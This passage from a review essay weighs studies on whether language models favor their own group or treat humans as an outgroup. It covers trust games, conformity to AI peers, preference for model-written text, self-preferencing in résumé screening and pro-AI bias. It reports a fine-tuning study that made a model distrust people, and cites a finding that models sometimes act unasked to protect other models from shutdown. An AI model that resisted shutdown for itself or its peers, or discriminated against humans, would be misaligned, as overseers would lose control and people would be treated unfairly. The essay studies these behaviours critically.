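A theoretical model shows how far a small bias of this kind might spread. In Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, a hundred simulated agents exchange opinions and learn whom to trust. Let $h$ be positive when an agent agrees with a message and negative when it disagrees, with larger values for stronger convictions. Agreement raises trust in the sender, and disagreement lowers it. A biased agent behaves as if its agreement were

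$h' = h + b$ for a sender with the same label, and $h' = h - b$ for a sender with the other label

Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and the agent mildly disagrees with a message ($h = -0.3$). The message counts as agreement (0.2) and raises trust if it comes from an insider, but counts as strong disagreement (−0.8) and lowers trust if it comes from an outsider.

Without any bias, the population still splits into two hostile camps, but the camps are unrelated to the labels. If enough agents are biased, the camps form along the labels instead, and in part of this range the two groups also come to hold opposing opinions. The agents only learn whom to trust and never copy a norm of favoring their group, so conformity isn't the only way a shared history could divide a population by label.

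Caticha and colleagues assumed the bias, however, and tested a language model only on the learning rule, not in this simulation. The model's opinions moved in the predicted direction in 94.7 percent of 550 measurements, and its trust did in 86 percent of 712. The study therefore supports the idea that interaction could magnify a model's bias, but it isn't evidence that models have one.

### Wording and whom models believe

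A stable trait of conformity or favoritism shouldn't depend much on how the prompt is phrased. Chen tried four wordings on all fifteen OpenAI models. In the free version, the label effect varied by 3 to 5 points, and writing "team" instead of "group" pushed two models to the ten-point maximum. In the costly version, a plain-prose wording reduced gpt-4.1-mini's history effect from 3.77 points to −0.10. The history effect stayed above 2 points under every wording on nine stronger models, and Chen makes the strong claim only for those.

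Experiments on whom models believe also suggest that favoritism is more than conformity to observed behavior. Soffer and colleagues showed twelve open models the answers of seven peers, who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned no groups, 16.4 percent when the peers belonged to the model's own color group, and 4.2 percent when they belonged to the other group. The models had no record of how either group behaved, so the color alone must have changed how much weight they gave the peers' answers.

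Most of this effect came from distrusting outsiders, which helped the models because the outsiders were wrong. When the models reasoned step by step, the three figures moved closer together, to 6.7, 8.0 and 4.8 percent. Reasoning doesn't always remove label effects, though. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini had label effects of 4.46 and 8.18 points in the free version of Chen's task.

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B detailed fictional personas instead of colors, each with an age, a job and interests. Each agent answered a question alone, then received two different wrong answers, one from a peer with a similar persona and one from a peer with a dissimilar persona. Agents that had been right at first switched to the similar peer's answer much more often than to the dissimilar peer's. When the researchers hid the personas, the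 difference shrank toward zero.

Although the agents again had no history of group behavior to copy, their personas gave the model characters to play. People tend to believe those who resemble them, so the model may have been playing its characters accurately. Telling agents to judge arguments only on their merits reduced the bias more than the other two remedies that Lei and colleagues tried. Because an instruction could reduce it, the bias looks more like a default than a deep preference.

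Neither study involved giving anything up. A model that more readily believes members of its own group might still divide money fairly, just as a person can trust a friend's judgment over a stranger's and still pay them both the same wage.

### Does models' giving fall with social distance?

No published study seems to have given language models Jones and Rachlin's task with the list of a hundred people. The nearest evidence comes from Lei and colleagues, who varied how much more similar one peer was to the agent than the other peer was. The bias increased steadily with this difference, with no jump at the boundary between ingroup and outgroup. This fits the idea that a group label works by making someone seem closer. But the agents were deciding whom to believe, and belief need not vary with similarity in the same way that generosity does.

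Chen compared newcomers with established members of the same group. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models gave established members about 9 points and newcomers about 1. Established members also had a record of generosity that newcomers lacked, so the gap may not reflect social distance alone. Most of the OpenAI models gave more to the poorer of two strangers when they had no history to go on, but once they had one, the recipient's wealth stopped making a difference. The villagers in Tiokhin and colleagues' study, by contrast, took need into account even among the people closest to them.

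People discount rewards roughly hyperbolically with delay, as they do with social distance, and researchers have measured how language models discount delayed rewards. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a discount rate $k$ of 0.0016 to 0.0025 per day for four models, compared with 0.013 for people. At these rates, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for people and after 400 to 625 days for the models. When two of the models played a heroin user, their rates rose by about 60 percent, which is similar to the difference between real heroin users and other people.

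Models discount delayed rewards only gently, but this is weak evidence that they would treat strangers almost as well as friends. Their answers to a questionnaire about imaginary money may only reflect what they have learned counts as a sensible answer. A direct test of social discounting would need to let the model keep something for itself, both with and without a persona. Researchers would also have to decide who counts as closest to the model. A person can name a sister or a best friend, but for a model without a persona, the closest other might be its current user, its developer or another copy of itself.

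## Whether language models treat humans as an outgroup

An agent's preference for the Blue group over the Gold group doesn't show its attitude to humans. To test whether a model sides with AIs, researchers have to make humans the other group, or at least have the model choose between something human and something artificial. They have done this with points, beliefs, money and pieces of writing, and the results are mixed.

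### Sixty-four agents and a group of humans

The most direct test is a version of Tajfel's task that Wang and colleagues gave to 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini. In one setting, the researchers randomly split the agents into two equal groups. In the other, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human. Each matrix had 13 columns, and lower-numbered columns favored the ingroup recipient when the recipients came from different groups. Column 7 gave both recipients the same amount.

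The researchers used three matrices, which differed in how much the outsider lost when the insider gained. These are the average columns the agents chose:

| Outsider's loss for each point the insider gains | Two insiders | Insider and outsider, both agents | Insider and human outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| About 1 point | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

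The bias against other agents was clear, and it was stronger when favoritism hurt the outsider less. In the second matrix, column 4 gives the insider 15 points and the outsider 9, which is close to what Tajfel's boys chose on a similar matrix. In the third, column 3 gives the insider 11 points and takes 10 from the outsider. The agents also favored the insider more over repeated trials.

When the other group was human, the bias disappeared on all three matrices. Some of it returned when the agents doubted that the other group was human.

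Wang and colleagues infer a norm of restraint toward humans, but their experiment shows only that the word "human" changed the agents' choices, which could have other explanations. The prompt addressed each agent as a numbered student, and the agent's profile described a boarding-school pupil. That pupil was presumably human, so calling the other group human may have given the two groups something in common. The word may also have made the task look like a test of fairness. Comparing it with another label, such as "teachers", would help separate these explanations.

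The agents treated the humans about as they treated each other. This is a little odd if the norm simply adds weight to human payoffs, because the extra weight would have had to cancel the group bias almost exactly on three matrices with different trade-offs. A rule of splitting evenly whenever humans are involved fits the results better. It would also protect humans less reliably, since many real decisions don't offer an even split.

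Expected returns could also explain the results. The prompt told agents that they would receive nothing in the current trial, but that their final outcome depended on what others gave them. When Karp and colleagues removed this dependence in their experiment with people, the favoritism disappeared. The agents may have favored insiders because they expected insiders to favor them in return, and treated humans evenly because they expected humans to be fair.

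The test also can't show whether the agents would give up anything for a human, because they lost nothing by splitting points evenly. Chen's agents showed much weaker label effects when they could keep points, so the bias against other agents might shrink in that case too. The humans existed only as a description in the prompt, so an agent that doubted their existence was right. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, while some of the 2026 models Chen tested split everything evenly with any group.

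### Whom models believe

Soffer and colleagues avoided the problem of invented characters by telling their twelve open models the truth, that they were AI assistants. They also told the models that some of the other participants were AI assistants and others were humans. The task was otherwise the one they used with color groups. This is how often the models gave up a correct answer for the wrong one that most or all of the seven peers had given:

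| Peers | Immediate answer | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Seven without labels, all wrong | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Seven AI assistants, all wrong | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Seven humans, all wrong | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Six AI assistants, wrong, and one human, right | 20.0% | 6.9% |

When the models answered immediately, AI peers swayed them significantly more than unlabeled peers did, while human peers swayed them slightly but not significantly less. The models followed peers from the other color group far less than unlabeled peers. The meaningless color labels made a bigger difference than the AI and human labels, with a gap of 12.2 percentage points between the two color groups and 5.6 between AI and human peers.

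In the last row of the table, the models sided with a wrong AI majority slightly more often when a human gave the right answer than when nobody disagreed. Soffer and colleagues worry about a human reviewer who objects to a change after several AI reviewers have approved it. However, a lone dissenter from the other color group increased conformity even more, from 16.4 to 22.5 percent, so the problem isn't specific to humans.

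Step-by-step reasoning cut conformity roughly in half and left no significant difference between conformity to AI peers and to human peers. Models that reason before they answer may therefore be less affected by whether a peer is labeled as AI or human, but developers often limit reasoning to save money.

A model might follow AI peers because it reasonably guesses that an AI assistant is better at multiple-choice science questions than an unspecified human, not out of loyalty. Another of the researchers' experiments makes this more plausible. They labeled the peers "safety-aligned" without saying whether the model itself was, so the label implied no shared membership. The models then followed a wrong majority 19.6 percent of the time, more often than they followed AI assistants. A label can evidently make peers more persuasive just by making them sound reliable.

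Models also give conflicting answers about whether they trust humans or machines more. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from 2024 or earlier to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, from recommending music to flying a plane. Every model gave the human a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points on a scale of 1 to 100. The models rated an "LLM agent" even lower than a plain algorithm, the opposite of what ingroup favoritism would produce.

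The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet 100 dollars on one of the two. One had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the cases, so a good bettor would have chosen it half the time. For predictions of students' performance, the models chose the algorithm about 70 percent of the time. Even for heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53 percent of the time and the cardiologist 35 percent, and made no choice in the rest.

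The same models rated humans higher but bet on algorithms. Neither result shows whom they would rather benefit. A model could have learned from human text that algorithms often predict better than experts do, and betting on the better predictor doesn't imply disloyalty to humans.

### Trust games with people and machines

Trust games come closer to the question because the model has to give something up. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used them to test whether how a model treats people depends on what it has read about them. They trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. Some copies read about users who mostly wanted to help others (prosocial training), while other copies read about users who had the same tasks but mostly wanted to exploit others (antisocial training).

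Each copy then played as the trustor, with ten dollars to send or keep. The researchers described the partner as a person, a user of AI assistants or an AI agent. In some versions, a random device decided how much to return. These are the average amounts sent after the copies had seen a record of ten past exchanges:

| Partner and record | After prosocial training | After antisocial training |
|---|---|---|
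| Person who had returned a good share | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| User of AI assistants who had returned a good share | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device that had returned a good share | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person who had returned little | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device that had returned little | $5.40 | $7.19 |

After antisocial training, the model sent almost nothing to a person with a bad record but most of its money to a device with the same record. So its distrust was specific to people, and strongest toward the kind of people it had read about. When the copies had no information about a partner's past, the kind of training affected what they sent to AI agents less than what they sent to people.

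Expected returns explain only part of this. When the partner was a user of AI assistants with a good record, the prosocial and antisocial copies both predicted that they would get back about 15 dollars if they sent all ten. Sending everything would therefore have been profitable, yet the antisocial copies sent only 3.70 dollars. The documents seem to have changed how willing the model was to deal with such users, not only what it expected from them. Results from a dictator version also hint at this. The prosocial copies gave more to users of AI assistants on average, but the antisocial copies varied a lot between training runs.

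The study suggests that a model can come to treat people worse than machines without any sense of belonging to a group of AIs. Training on text that describes people behaving badly may be enough. Because the researchers created the distrust themselves, the study doesn't show that an ordinary model treats humans as outsiders. However, stated beliefs about users shifted even when the antisocial documents made up 1 percent of the training text, and real reports of fraud and other misuse of AI could easily enter the training data of future models.

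Some results are erratic, however. After three bad exchanges, both kinds of copy sent a person nothing, but after ten, the prosocial copies sent $4.30. A second model, OLMo, also sent an unfamiliar person more after prosocial training than after antisocial training ($3.40 against $1.10), although it expected slightly less back.

A model's ingroup could also be only itself rather than all AIs. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated public goods game. They told each model that it was playing against either "another AI agent" or itself, and cooperation differed significantly between the two conditions. The experiment had no human partners, so it can't show how models would treat humans. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes act to protect other models from being shut down without being asked to.

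### A taste for model-written text

The best-known evidence that models are biased against humans comes from their choices between pieces of writing. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They had five models write their own versions, and then asked the same models which product, paper or film they would recommend. Each choice was between a human's description and a model's description of the same item, with no indication of who had written which. People made the same choices for texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are the results for GPT-4:

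| Item | Models chose GPT-4's version | People chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 89% | 36% |
| Paper | 78% | 61% |
| Film | 70% | 58% |

If the models preferred GPT-4's descriptions only because they were better, people should have preferred them about as often. The models chose them far more often than people did for products, and somewhat more often for films. For film summaries written by GPT-3.5, the models showed no stronger preference than people did (56 percent for models, 57 for people). Only 13 people took part, six for each type of item, so the human figures are rough.

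Laurito and colleagues call the preference a potential form of implicit discrimination against humans. Yu (2025) objected in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the models never learned who had written each text, so the bias may have little to do with recognizing an AI author. Laurito and colleagues had already said that they didn't test for such recognition. In *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), they defended their choice of human texts. They argued that online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and academics put a lot of effort into abstracts, so the models weren't just rejecting careless amateur writing. This answers doubts about the quality of the human texts, but not Yu's objection about recognition.

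A reanalysis in 2026 asked whether the models at least preferred their own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the original data on all 25 combinations of writer and chooser for each type of item. Let $y_{ij}$ be the share of choices in which model $j$ preferred model $i$'s text to the human's. Then

$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \delta_{ij}$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ measures how much all the models like $i$'s writing, and $b_j$ measures how much $j$ likes model-written text in general. The last term is a fixed premium when a model judges its own text ($i = j$) and zero otherwise. (The equation leaves out random error.)

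For products, models chose their own text over human text 78.8 percent of the time and other models' text over human text 77.5 percent of the time, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Across all three types of item, the difference was 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test whether this could be chance, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of assigning which text counted as each model's own, and 17 of them produced a difference at least as large. The test would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points but could have missed one of two or three. Żatuchin discloses running a company with a commercial interest in the answer, but the calculations use public data.

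All five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them between 77 and 95 percent of the time. This preference may come from familiarity. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and coauthors in which model judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it.

Other studies do find that models prefer their own output. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested models that screen résumés. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), the models preferred résumés they had written to those by humans or other models, even when the content was of equal quality, and the bias ranged from 68 to 88 percent across major models. But Żatuchin describes a study by Yang and coauthors in which eight of 20 model judges favored their own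 text and nine favored other models' text.

Even a strong preference for one's own style would not amount to group loyalty, because it depends on what the text is like rather than on who is behind it. A human seller who has a chatbot rewrite an advertisement gains from the models' preference just as much as an AI seller would, and an AI that wrote like a human would lose out. Laurito and colleagues expect the bias to favor people who use AI to write. The reason may hardly matter to an applicant whose résumé a model rejects, but applicants can escape a bias against their prose by changing it, which would not help them with a bias against humans.

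To test for loyalty, researchers need to keep the text the same and change only the name of the author. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one short story in 99 styles. They paired 30 of Queneau's versions with versions by GPT-4, and had 556 people and 13 models choose which passage in a pair better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw the true authors, and some saw the authors swapped. This is how often they chose GPT-4's passage:

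| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The bias toward text labeled as human is the difference between the last two rows, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models. Models preferred GPT-4's passages when they were labeled as Queneau's and rejected the same passages when they were labeled as GPT-4's. The bias was about as large when the labels read only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. In a second experiment, 14 models judged text written by all 14 of them, and the bias toward the human label was 25.8 points.

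If models treated AIs as their ingroup when judging writing, the AI label should have made their judgments more favorable, but it made them less favorable. This doesn't show that models treat humans as the ingroup. People often write that machines can't be creative, and a model that has learned this opinion would mark down AI writing regardless of who gets the credit. The preference for model-written text also disappeared in this experiment when there were no labels, so it may be limited to texts like advertisements and abstracts.

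### Favoring AI as a subject

Models seem to rate AI highly as a field. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or what kind of company to start. The questions didn't mention AI, but it appeared in 75 percent of the lists, usually in first place. Recommending AI could be good advice, so the researchers also compared the models' estimates with official records.

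The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11.0 percent and salaries for closely matched jobs outside AI by 3.5 percent. Changing only the job title in a description from an ordinary one to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10 percent. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other qualifications AI programs award, by about 28 percent more than for similar computing programs. Both kinds of estimate were skewed toward AI in all 11 models.

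A model could pick up this enthusiasm from its training text, since people have written a great deal about the promise of AI. The workers whose salaries the models overestimated were also all human, and believing that AI is a lucrative field is different from wanting AIs to have more at the expense of humans.
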